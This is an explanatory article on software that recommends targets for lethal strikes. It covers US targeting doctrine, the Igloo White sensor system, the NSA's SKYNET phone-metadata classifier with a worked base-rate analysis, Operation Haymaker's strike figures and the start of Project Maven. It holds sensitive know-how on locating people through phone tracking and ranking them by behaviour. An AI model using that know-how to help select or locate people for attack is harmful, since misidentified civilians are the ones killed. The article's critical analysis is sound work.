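# AI-Assisted Targeting: Software That Recommends Targets for Lethal Strikes

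## How a military target is selected, and how the process came to be automated

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to propose what an armed force should attack. The software combines data from sensors and intelligence records, marks buildings, vehicles or people as possible targets, and passes them to humans who decide whether to strike. The armed forces of the United States, Israel and Ukraine have used such systems in war. The systems are used within a much older staff procedure, in which people check or approve something at several points. A statement such as "a human approved the strike" therefore means little unless it is clear which point it refers to.

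The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine that US forces follow when several services fight together, gives a detailed public account of the procedure. It defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that a commander might engage. A target may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. The targeting cycle is the staff process that starts with a commander's aims and covers choosing, approving and striking targets, then assessing the result. It has six phases, and staff may work on several at once. Commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances, so this guide to how staff should work doesn't prove what any headquarters did on a given day.

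US doctrine classifies targets as deliberate or dynamic according to the time available. Staff plan strikes on deliberate targets in advance from a list. Dynamic targets are ones that a force finds, or decides to strike, during an operation, usually within the current 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, either kind of target can be fixed or mobile. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets, and a building becomes a dynamic target if somebody identifies it too late for the plan.

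### A deliberate target: the suspected depot

Suppose that analysts suspect a group of warehouses outside a town of holding ammunition for an enemy brigade.

The cycle begins with objectives, before anyone looks at the warehouses. The joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in the operation, sets these objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target matter most, what criteria staff must use to identify them, and who else may approve them. If the objective is to keep the brigade from attacking within a month, its ammunition becomes a higher priority. The staff also choose how they will later measure success. Software plays a modest part at this stage. Targeteers, the specialists who prepare targets, use it to search databases for relevant sites and link them to the objective.

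The next step, target development, starts with the enemy's supply system as a whole. Analysts ask how much the depot contributes to that system, how soon its loss would affect the front, how quickly the enemy could rebuild it, and what reserves exist elsewhere. If the brigade keeps most of its shells in other places, destroying the warehouses achieves little, even if everyone is certain of their contents. Software can model these dependencies, such as how a power cut would affect fuel production.

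Somebody then nominates the warehouses, which means proposing them as a target. The warehouses receive an identification number and an electronic folder of images, text and legal notes. When the folder meets a set standard, the staff add the warehouses to a list of candidates. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet them by checking whether the folder describes the site's function correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. Every deliberate target must, however, pass validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when US forces may use force.

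In 2018 the software for this phase mostly stored, retrieved and modelled information. More recent systems can also match new images against old records, rank candidate targets, or nominate targets. People still make the formal decision to validate a target.

During the same phase, the staff compare candidates with the no-strike list, which names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. NATO (2016) records a German reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, which states that an attack on a listed site does not always violate the law because the site may be listed for policy reasons. The list's practical value depends on someone keeping it current and on the site being included.

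In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists choose a weapon. The central calculation, called weaponeering, estimates how many weapons of a given type are needed to produce the wanted effect on the target. Programs use the target's size, shape and hardness and the aircraft's altitude, range and angle of attack to predict the damage from each pairing of weapon and aircraft. They can also recommend the pairing that uses the smallest force. The results hold only for the conditions entered, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that small changes in those conditions can invalidate them.

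Trained staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, which covers the civilian harm the strike is likely to cause, using a formal method that has weaknesses. The estimate informs the commander's judgement but may not replace it, because the doctrine forbids settling the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

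The commander's approval comes in the fourth phase. Planners merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority, match aircraft and munitions to it, and brief the commander, who approves, rejects or changes it. If the draft holds more targets than the force can strike in the period, planners draw a line across it where they expect resources to run out. The commander, or a delegate, therefore decides about the warehouses as one entry on a list, based on a folder and a briefing that other people prepared.

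Orders then go to the unit that will fly the mission. Its planners should check that the depot still matters to the objective, that its location is correct, and that the strike will not interfere with other friendly operations. Software sends the approved list and the orders between headquarters.

After the strike, analysts assess the physical damage, how the weapons performed and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Programs read the incoming mission reports and fill in the assessment forms. Once the headquarters approves a report, a machine-readable copy automatically updates the databases, so a mistake in the report would spread to them too.

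The Joint Chiefs of Staff class all these tools as "decision support technology". They urge commanders to automate steps where they can, but note that no single tool automated the whole process in 2018. They also warn that a system that pulls in weather data from another machine can deliver it to a user who doesn't know its limits or whether a forecaster has looked at it. The user may then weigh risks using expired information, and the same problem can arise with other kinds of data.

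### A dynamic target: the truck on the road

Now suppose that during the same operation, a drone camera shows a truck that may be carrying rocket tubes. The staff have no folder on it. They work through six steps that US doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence is commonly called the kill chain, and it is part of the execution phase of the larger cycle.

A person or software first has to detect the truck. Computer vision, software that detects and labels objects in images or video, can scan hours of footage and mark the few seconds that contain a vehicle of interest. The staff then judge whether the truck needs action now, can wait for the deliberate process, or is not a target. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. If it is not a target, they drop it from consideration or add it to the no-strike list.

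In the fix step, staff establish exactly where the truck is and what it is. Software can line up a radio signal with the video and compare the vehicle's shape with stored examples. The staff seek positive identification, which means identifying a target from its observed characteristics, by eye, by its electronic emissions or by other technical means. Allies disagree about which phase this belongs in. Italy entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine, holding that identification always falls in the execution phase in dynamic targeting, but not necessarily in other targeting.

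During tracking, software can follow the truck from frame to frame and from one camera to the next. People decide which other tasks will go without a drone so that one can keep watching the truck. If the sensors lose the truck under a bridge, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix, since the truck that comes out may be a different one.

Most of the decisions happen in the step called "target". The staff confirm that the truck is a valid target under the guidance and the law, check the no-strike list, estimate the danger to civilians, choose a weapon and clear the airspace, and an authorised person approves the attack. Software can list the weapons within reach, rank them and run the damage estimate. In the "engage" step, a crew receives the order and is supposed to watch until the end for any change that would alter the decision. The first assessment is a quick check of whether the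 weapon hit. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise another attack.

In this sequence the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the same general standard of care as in deliberate targeting, but they accept that the staff may know less about the target when they strike it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find and fix a target almost at once, and coordination and approval may then take much less time. The Joint Chiefs also note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing tie up sensors, while targeting and engaging tie up people and require decisions. Faster detection alone therefore sends more candidate targets to the same number of officers. The officers then let some go or spend less time on each, or a commander looks for software to speed up decisions as well.

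### The law, and the line between advice and autonomy

Three legal duties apply to both kinds of target. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be lawful.

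Targeting software has to approximate the legal category of "military objective". An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. To show how circumstances matter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a building such as a school, which becomes a military objective if enemy troops take up position in it and may stop being one if they leave. A database entry can therefore be correct when an analyst writes it but wrong when a pilot relies on it, even if the building itself has not changed. States also define the category differently. The United States includes objects that sustain an enemy's capacity to make war, although the treaty definition does not mention them.

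Every program in the two examples is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference is whether a human or the system takes the last step, which has little to do with how advanced the software is. The same image classifier could mark the truck on an officer's screen or steer a munition into it. With a decision-support system, the officer can still refuse, given enough time and information. Much of the dispute over whether the two kinds of system need the same rules is about how far officers have that time and information in practice.

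### Igloo White, 1967 to 1973

The wish to automate parts of this work is older than machine learning. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping the flow of troops and supplies to the South. He consulted the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), they met him that August and proposed a barrier across Vietnam, along with a field of mines and battery-powered sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that the North used to supply its forces. The Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the scheme, and General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, thought it "highly theoretical", but McNamara went ahead. Little came of the manned barrier, but the electronic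 system in Laos survived, and the Air Force ran it under the name Igloo White from late 1967.

The process began with sensors, which aircraft dropped in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. Some carried microphones and hung in the trees by their parachutes. Others plunged into the ground, with only an antenna, shaped like weed stalks, left showing. The most common type measured ground vibrations. The network had some 20,000 sensors, and because their batteries lasted only weeks, aircraft had to keep dropping more. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the official Air Force history of the campaign, the cheapest model cost $619 in the spring of 1972.

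The signals were too weak to reach a ground station, so relay aircraft circled over the trail day and night. At first these were converted airliners with a crew of 17 or 18, some of whom analysed the data on board in case the link or the computers failed. The Air Force later replaced them with small single-engined aeroplanes that each carried one pilot and a cabin full of electronics, partly because losing an airliner would have killed so many trained people.

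The relays sent the signals to a guarded building at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where about 400 Air Force personnel worked with two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available. The computers stored maps of the trail and each sensor's position. When a convoy passed along a string of sensors, the order and timing of the signals showed its direction and speed, so analysts could predict where the trucks would be minutes later.

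The centre then passed the target information to commanders, who sent aircraft, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Under good conditions, a strike could arrive within five minutes. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors were listening devices and could not locate a vehicle precisely, so instead of aiming at trucks, crews covered the zone where the trucks ought to be with weapons that spread over an area.

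On this account, Igloo White was a decision-support system, which informed commanders who then decided whether to bomb. *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, opens with Igloo White and gives the computers a larger role. Edwards writes that they could also control the release of the bombs while the pilot sat and watched. Even in those cases, officers had chosen to send the aircraft.

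How well it worked depends on which count you accept. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports how many trucks the Seventh Air Force, which ran the strikes, claimed to have destroyed or damaged on the trail in three successive dry seasons. It also reports the discounts that others applied to those claims. The last two columns below apply those discounts to each season's claim.

| Dry season | Seventh Air Force claim | After the 30 per cent discount that Senate staff said most officials used | After the 75 per cent discount that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency applied to pilots' claims |
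|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Senate staff added, somewhat sarcastically, that the claim for the latest year was well above the number of trucks the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, also asked the CIA for its best estimate of the supplies the campaign had stopped. His request is in the file for the agency's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970).

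The sceptics' numbers were not measurements either, since the 75 per cent was an arbitrary formula. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later compared the claims with the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported from its allies and found that they roughly matched. He thought this did not prove the claims but made them a reasonable basis for discussion. The published totals do not show how many of the trucks Igloo White had found, and the gunships that did best against trucks mostly located their own targets, so the computer centre's effect on the count is unknown.

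The problem was at the assessment stage. Nalty describes a night bomber, the B-57G, whose crews claimed to have destroyed 363 of the 565 trucks they attacked. In most cases no wreckage lay on the road afterwards, and the aircraft could not film its own results because the explosions blinded the camera. The sensors had a similar problem. In 1971 the Air Force tested 44 devices that detected the ignition of petrol engines. They agreed with other nearby sensors about 80 per cent of the time, but the test did not check them against a count of actual trucks. The devices also responded to lightning and did not detect diesel engines.

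Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, set off false alarms in the seismic sensors. Once the North Vietnamese learned what the devices were, they destroyed some, drove animals along the trail to trigger others, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical "people sniffers". According to Edwards, they also used tape recordings of truck engines. One microphone recorded a North Vietnamese sergeant sending a soldier up a tree for the sensor's parachute, because he wanted the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. Work crews built a mile or two of new road a day, some of it on routes with no sensors, and in 1972 tanks came all the way down the trail undetected.

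Good traffic data was not enough to ensure good target choices. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre during one of the campaigns, complained that aircraft bombed essentially the same choke points every dry season. The North Vietnamese could predict the strikes and placed their repair crews and anti-aircraft guns accordingly.

The Air Force switched off the computers at the end of December 1972, and the last sensors, which it had left to watch the ceasefire, ran down in mid-1973. Nalty estimates that the system cost about two billion dollars to build and at least as much again to run, and concludes that the bombing did no more than inconvenience the enemy. During planning for the ceasefire, General Lucius Clay, who then commanded the Pacific Air Forces, doubted that sensors could "distinguish between friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic". This had hardly seemed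 to matter during the bombing, because the sensors only had to detect movement, and analysts had assumed from the start that a truck on the trail at night was an enemy truck.

### Network-centric warfare

The ambition to automate targeting lasted longer than the system. Westmoreland, who by then was Army Chief of Staff and had come to support the idea, told an audience of Army supporters in October 1969 that future forces would locate, track and target an enemy almost instantly, using data links, computers to evaluate intelligence, and automated fire control.

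The idea got its lasting name in January 1998, when Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski of the US Navy and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, published *Network-Centric Warfare* in the Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. They argued that armed forces should think mainly in terms of networks rather than platforms, meaning individual ships, aircraft and tanks. An information network would connect a grid of sensors to a grid of weapons, so that a ship could fire at something that only a distant aircraft had seen. One of their models was the retailer Wal-Mart, which sent sales data from its tills directly to suppliers, who restocked the shelves without waiting for an order from head office.

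They saw the military gain as "speed of command". A force that moves from observation to action faster than its enemy does can shut off the enemy's options one by one until it has no workable plan. By this argument, speed is worth having for its own sake, whatever the target, and staffs come to treat the time between a sensor's detection and a weapon's release as a number to reduce.

This argument has considerable merit when the target's identity is not in doubt, as with a missile already in flight. It fits the Laotian trail less well. Aircraft there could sometimes arrive five minutes after a signal, but it was still hard to tell what had set off the sensor and what the bombs had hit.

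In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise staffs to save time on targets that pose an immediate danger or will soon disappear by compressing the decision cycle, giving authority to whichever headquarters has the best information, and coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance. Under this arrangement, an officer makes some of the judgements about the truck with the rocket tubes days before anybody sees it, by deciding what will count as a rocket launcher and how much risk to bystanders is acceptable.

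## SKYNET: ranking phone users as suspected couriers

Deciding days ahead what will count as a rocket launcher is fairly safe, because few other things look like one. In its drone campaigns after 2001, the United States applied the same method to people. The early strikes outside declared war zones targeted men whom the CIA or the military knew by name. Later, the United States also attacked people whose names it did not know, based on their behavior. Officials and reporters call these signature strikes, after the pattern of behavior, or signature, that analysts associate with militants.

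Named targets went through a long approval process, according to the "Drone Papers", secret military slides that an anonymous intelligence source gave to The Intercept, which published them in 2015. For Yemen and Somalia, analysts summarized their case against a suspect on a "baseball card" and sent it up to the president, who took 58 days on average to sign. US forces then had 60 days to carry out the strike. In June 2012, special operations forces had President Obama's approval to strike 16 people in Yemen and four in Somalia.

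In a signature strike, the attackers need not know the target's name. Just Security's *Where's the "Metadata"?* quotes a June 2013 NBC News report on how analysts picked such targets. They tracked where an unknown person went and whom he met, called and emailed, then looked for overlaps with known militants. Half a dozen current and former officials told NBC that signature strikes generally killed combatants, but conceded that intelligence officers did not always know who those combatants were. That concession weakens the claim, because if nobody can name the dead, the main reason to think they were combatants is the pattern that prompted the strike.

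It is unclear how often software supplied the pattern. According to *Killer algorithms*, a 2018 opinion piece in The Jordan Times, most drone strikes were signature strikes, and the humans who fired almost certainly followed a program's recommendation. The writer inferred this from the shortage of American informants in Yemen and had not seen how anyone chose a target.

### Finding a person through a phone

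Phone metadata records which numbers took part in a call, when, for how long, and through which cell towers. Just Security distinguishes two uses of phone data that much writing on drones conflates. An agency can study calling patterns to decide who is a militant, or it can track a handset to find somebody it has already decided to attack. The Intercept (2015) quotes a May 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, that "we kill people based on metadata", which could describe either use.

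The evidence for phone tracking is much better. The Intercept (2014) described GILGAMESH, an NSA system that used a device on the underside of a drone to imitate a cell tower. The target's phone connected to the device, and operators could then locate the phone to within 30 feet. A former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret raids, said anonymously that phone tracking had triggered "almost 90 percent" of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan. Caitlin Hayden, a White House spokeswoman, replied that the government's assessments did not rest on a single piece of information. Both statements may be true, because the operator also said that a strike required at least two sources of intelligence, though both often came from the NSA.

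Tracking locates a phone, which someone other than the suspect may be carrying. The operator described Taliban leaders who mixed their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and left with different ones. Other targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to relatives. The source of the Drone Papers told The Intercept that analysts sometimes learned months or years later that the phone they had been following belonged to the suspect's mother. In *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the stakes with those of advertising, where a wrong location means someone sees an ad for a distant restaurant.

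If analysts have wrongly decided that a man is a militant, tracking his phone more accurately makes the strike more likely to kill him without correcting their mistake.

### What SKYNET measured

SKYNET was an NSA program for deciding which phone users deserved attention. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists and that The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). One set, dated 5 June 2012, describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. A year earlier, US forces had killed Osama bin Laden after the CIA followed a courier to his house.

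SKYNET used bulk call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. The NSA's analysts scored every selector (an identifier such as a phone number or SIM) that had appeared in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan, about 55 million in all. Because one person may own several SIMs and a family may share one, this figure is not a count of people, though press accounts often report it as 55 million people.

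For each selector, the software calculated 80 features. The companion slides that The Intercept released list behaviour that interested the analysts: receiving calls but making none, frequently changing SIM or handset, repeatedly powering down, travelling overnight and visiting airports. One query looks for people who travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and for the people they called on arrival. The phones of known couriers had connected to more cell towers than a typical Pakistani phone, as presumably had the phones of people who travel for work, such as lorry drivers and salesmen.

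The analysts had seven examples, each consisting of a known courier's phone number and SIM identity. Their first method averaged the couriers' features into a single profile, the centroid, and ranked other phones by their closeness to it. A threshold low enough to flag half the couriers also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million phones out of 55 million.

They then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers in a week, and the next whether it made any outgoing calls. The software picks the questions that best separate the couriers from the other phones in the training data. A single tree often picks up coincidences in that data, such as several couriers having travelled on a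 Tuesday. A random forest therefore builds many trees, each from a random sample of the cases and a random selection of features, and averages their results into a score. The coincidences differ from tree to tree, so averaging partly cancels them out.

To test the forest, the analysts hid one courier pair, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, and checked how the hidden pair scored. They did this for each pair in turn, and assumed that none of the random selectors belonged to a courier. Later they added training examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, hosts a copy of the slides with a legible version of the results:

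| Method | Ordinary phones wrongly flagged when half the couriers are missed | Phones already under surveillance among the top 500 | Among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports added | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The last two columns come from a run over all 55 million selectors. Six of the top 100 were already under surveillance, 46 times what chance would produce, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". But surveillance shows only that somebody at the NSA already suspected the phone's user of something. The visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a man described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The chance figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the agency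 was already monitoring some 70,000 Pakistani selectors, very few of which can have belonged to al-Qaeda couriers.

Adding the numbers from the reports did not improve every measure. The analysts also averaged the reciprocal of each hidden courier's rank, so a courier in tenth place counted as 1/10. This average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14, which suggests that the couriers closest to the top had slipped down the list.

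Among the selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide gives his terrorist watch-list number and employer, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan "absolutely" denied both memberships to The Intercept. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages, and Peter Bergen, another journalist who had interviewed bin Laden, called him a first-class reporter. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so he was probably under suspicion before SKYNET scored his phone. SKYNET may well have been correct that the phone was used like a courier's, since a reporter who meets militants in several cities travels and makes calls much as a courier does, but call records could not have shown the analysts why he made the trips.

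### How many of the flagged phones belong to couriers

A false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent means that 0.008 per cent of ordinary phones are wrongly flagged, not that a flagged phone almost certainly belongs to a courier. To judge a flagged phone, an analyst needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of couriers in the whole population.

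Call the base rate b, and let recall r be the share of real couriers whom the classifier flags. The false positive rate f is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. In a population of N phones there are bN couriers, and the classifier flags brN of them. There are (1 − b)N other phones, and it flags (1 − b)fN of those. Precision is the first group of flagged phones divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

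precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

With 55 million phones and a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent, the classifier wrongly flags about 4,400. Suppose that 2,000 of the phones belong to couriers. At a recall of 50 per cent, the classifier finds 1,000 of them. Its precision is then about 18.5 per cent, the share of the 5,400 flagged phones that belong to couriers.

Nobody has published the true number of couriers, so 2,000 is only an illustration. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed number of couriers, at each of the random forest's two false positive rates.

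| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged at 50% recall | Precision if f = 0.18% | Precision if f = 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 9.2% | 69.5% |

At the lower false positive rate, half of the flagged phones would be couriers' phones only if Pakistan had about 8,800 of them. Al-Qaeda's senior leaders, in hiding and wary of contact, can hardly have employed so many. (For the same reason, the 90 per cent accuracy that reporters later attributed to Lavender, an Israeli program that scored people in Gaza, means little until one knows what it is a percentage of.)

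The classifier is still useful for choosing which phones to examine next. If there were 2,000 couriers, a phone picked at random would have a 1 in 27,500 chance of belonging to one, while a flagged phone would have a better than 1 in 6 chance. Analysts could also start with the top few hundred scores, where precision may be higher than in the full list.

How well the next check removes false alarms depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose an independent check passes 90 per cent of real couriers and 1 per cent of other people. Applied to the 5,400 phones, it would leave 900 couriers and 44 others, a precision of about 95 per cent. But an ordinary traveller listed because of his journeys will also pass a check that looks at journeys. A rule that requires two sources gives much less protection if both draw on the same phone records.

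### Patrick Ball's criticism and the replies

The slides attracted wide attention in February 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball to examine them. Ball was the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which compiles statistics on human rights abuses. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, he called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". His main objection, quoted in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), was that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that if the NSA used the same records for both, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit".

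His objection does not apply to the couriers, because the slides show that the analysts hid each pair before training the model on the rest. But the slides do not make clear whether the analysts used the same 100,000 ordinary phones for both training and testing. A random forest can come close to memorising its training cases. If the analysts tested it on phones it had already learned to treat as ordinary, it would flag very few of them, and the false alarm rate would be much lower than on 55 million unfamiliar phones.

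Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* raised a different objection, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. He questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose whom to attack. The Just Security commentary considers it unlikely that officials relied on the program alone, and more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used to make decisions. The slides offer limited support for this view. They assign a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports, and measure success by phones under surveillance. The bin Laden case also gave the agency a reason to keep a courier alive, because a dead courier could not lead it to anyone else.

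No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. The headline claim that the program may have killed thousands of innocent people combined an error rate with a count of drone deaths, without evidence linking the two. ZME Science also claimed that the NSA had been targeting people with SKYNET's help since as early as 2007. That year probably comes from a mistaken date. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) dates the companion slides to January 2007, although they contain travel records from November 2011.

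Public evidence also doesn't rule out that a high score started the surveillance that ended in someone's death. The NSA did not answer The Intercept's questions about the program. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker who believed the US government was trying to kill him, brought a lawsuit that might have forced some disclosure. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, a judge dismissed the case after the government invoked state secrets.

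### Why a classifier of people is hard to check

The small number of confirmed cases makes recall hard to estimate. If a classifier finds four couriers out of seven, its true recall could be anywhere between about 18 and 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, which is consistent with anything from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms nationwide, even if the test was otherwise sound. Simply Statistics' *Autonomous killing machines won't look like the Terminator* (2015) argues more generally that the rarity of true positives probably distorts the error rates of any program like this.

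The test cases also resembled the training cases. All seven pairs belonged to couriers whom the NSA already knew about and who worked for one organisation. Their phones mostly clustered together when the analysts grouped them by behaviour. Hiding one pair and finding it using the other six measures how well the software finds similar couriers. The test could not include a courier who had escaped notice because he behaved differently or carried no phone.

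More examples would help only if they were labelled correctly. The added phones came from reports that mentioned couriers, and the analysts kept those with "interesting" travel. Because the analysts chose these phones partly by the behaviour SKYNET measured, a forest trained on them would partly learn what analysts found interesting. The assumption that none of the random phones belonged to couriers could also make SKYNET look less accurate than it was. If Pakistan had 2,000 couriers' phones, a random 100,000 would include three or four of them, and one or two of the eight "false alarms" might have been correct.

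Software can accurately identify who fits a loose definition of "militant" and still mark people who cannot lawfully be attacked. Just Security notes that being a "terrorist" or belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make a person a lawful target, because lawful targeting depends largely on what a person does, above all whether he takes a direct part in hostilities. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, in the edition then in force, said that customary law contains no such presumption and that commanders should decide in good faith on the information they had. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for doubt.

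People's behaviour changes once the model is in use. Frequent SIM-swapping was one of SKYNET's warning signs. Taliban leaders swapped SIMs because they knew about the tracking, but they could as easily have stopped swapping them. Civilians' habits change too. Fighting between the army and the Taliban drove families out of Pakistan's tribal areas, and people who are fleeing make unusual journeys, switch off their phones and borrow other people's. An error rate measured in a quiet month may therefore not hold during the next offensive.

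Strike results could show whether some identifications were correct, if investigators found out who the dead were. But the source of the Drone Papers said that the military labelled men it killed in a strike "enemy killed in action" unless evidence emerged that they were not combatants. If developers used those records to check or retrain a classifier, most wrong identifications would count as successes.

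### Operation Haymaker

The Drone Papers give figures for Operation Haymaker, a campaign to hunt al-Qaeda and Taliban members in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that in five months of 2012 US forces carried out 27 airstrikes, which killed 155 people. Nineteen were "jackpots", meaning the intended targets. The slides do not make clear whether the 155 include the 19, but either way nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. Over 14 months the airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots, a figure the article gives as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another.

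The military's table shows a success rate of 70 per cent for the same five months, calculated by dividing the 19 jackpots by the 27 strikes. This excludes the other people killed. Dividing the jackpots by the 155 deaths gives 12 per cent. The 27 ground raids in those months led to 13 jackpots, two reported deaths and 61 captures, and captured people can be questioned to establish their identity.

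These figures describe Haymaker missions, not SKYNET or signature strikes. According to the source, every Haymaker mission set out to find one particular person, and US forces in the area had informants as well as phone tracking. The figures are also not a count of civilians, because the other dead may have included fighters travelling with the target. The source thought most were groups of men or teenage boys. The numbers cover one campaign and come from one leak. The US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment because the campaign remained classified.

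One Haymaker case shows that even when staff had named their target, it could be unclear whom a strike had killed. In October 2012 staff asked for permission to kill Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander, and rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. Days later a drone crew matched a man in a white cap to a signal linked to Munib and killed the man. The official summary recorded an enemy killed in action and said his identity was still to be confirmed. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the previous day. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike and its date, or the man in the white cap was someone else.

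## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to the Maven Smart System

By 2017 US drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described teams of analysts who worked around the clock and still got through only a fraction of one drone's footage. Much of their job was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. Nobody looked at most of the data. The Defense Department was hiring analysts as fast as it could, but adding another 1,000 was not feasible, according to *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), Trajectory Magazine's report on a speech by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the attempt to automate the work.

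Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had started that attempt on 26 April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), gave the team the shorter name Project Maven. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). It was to organise the labelling of data, find computing power, and add algorithms to existing systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect and classify objects in video and alert analysts to them. Work wrote about "actionable intelligence" and did not mention strikes. Breaking Defense (2017) described the project as "not SkyNet", meaning the computer in the *Terminator* films rather than the NSA's program.

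Experts in industry and universities had advised the department to start with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars seemed to qualify, but the stakes depended on how people used the count. Allen pointed out that analysts could use the same footage to decide whether a person was taking part in hostilities and was therefore open to attack.

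At a conference that summer, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the team, said he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The immediate focus was 38 classes of object. He said artificial intelligence "will not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon". In early December 2017, just over six months after the money arrived, intelligence analysts began using the first algorithms on real drone missions against ISIS.

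### How a detector learns to mark a truck

The project's largest early job was labelling images by hand, one at a time. By December people had labelled more than 150,000, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. To label a truck, a person draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains it, called a bounding box, and picks its class from a list.

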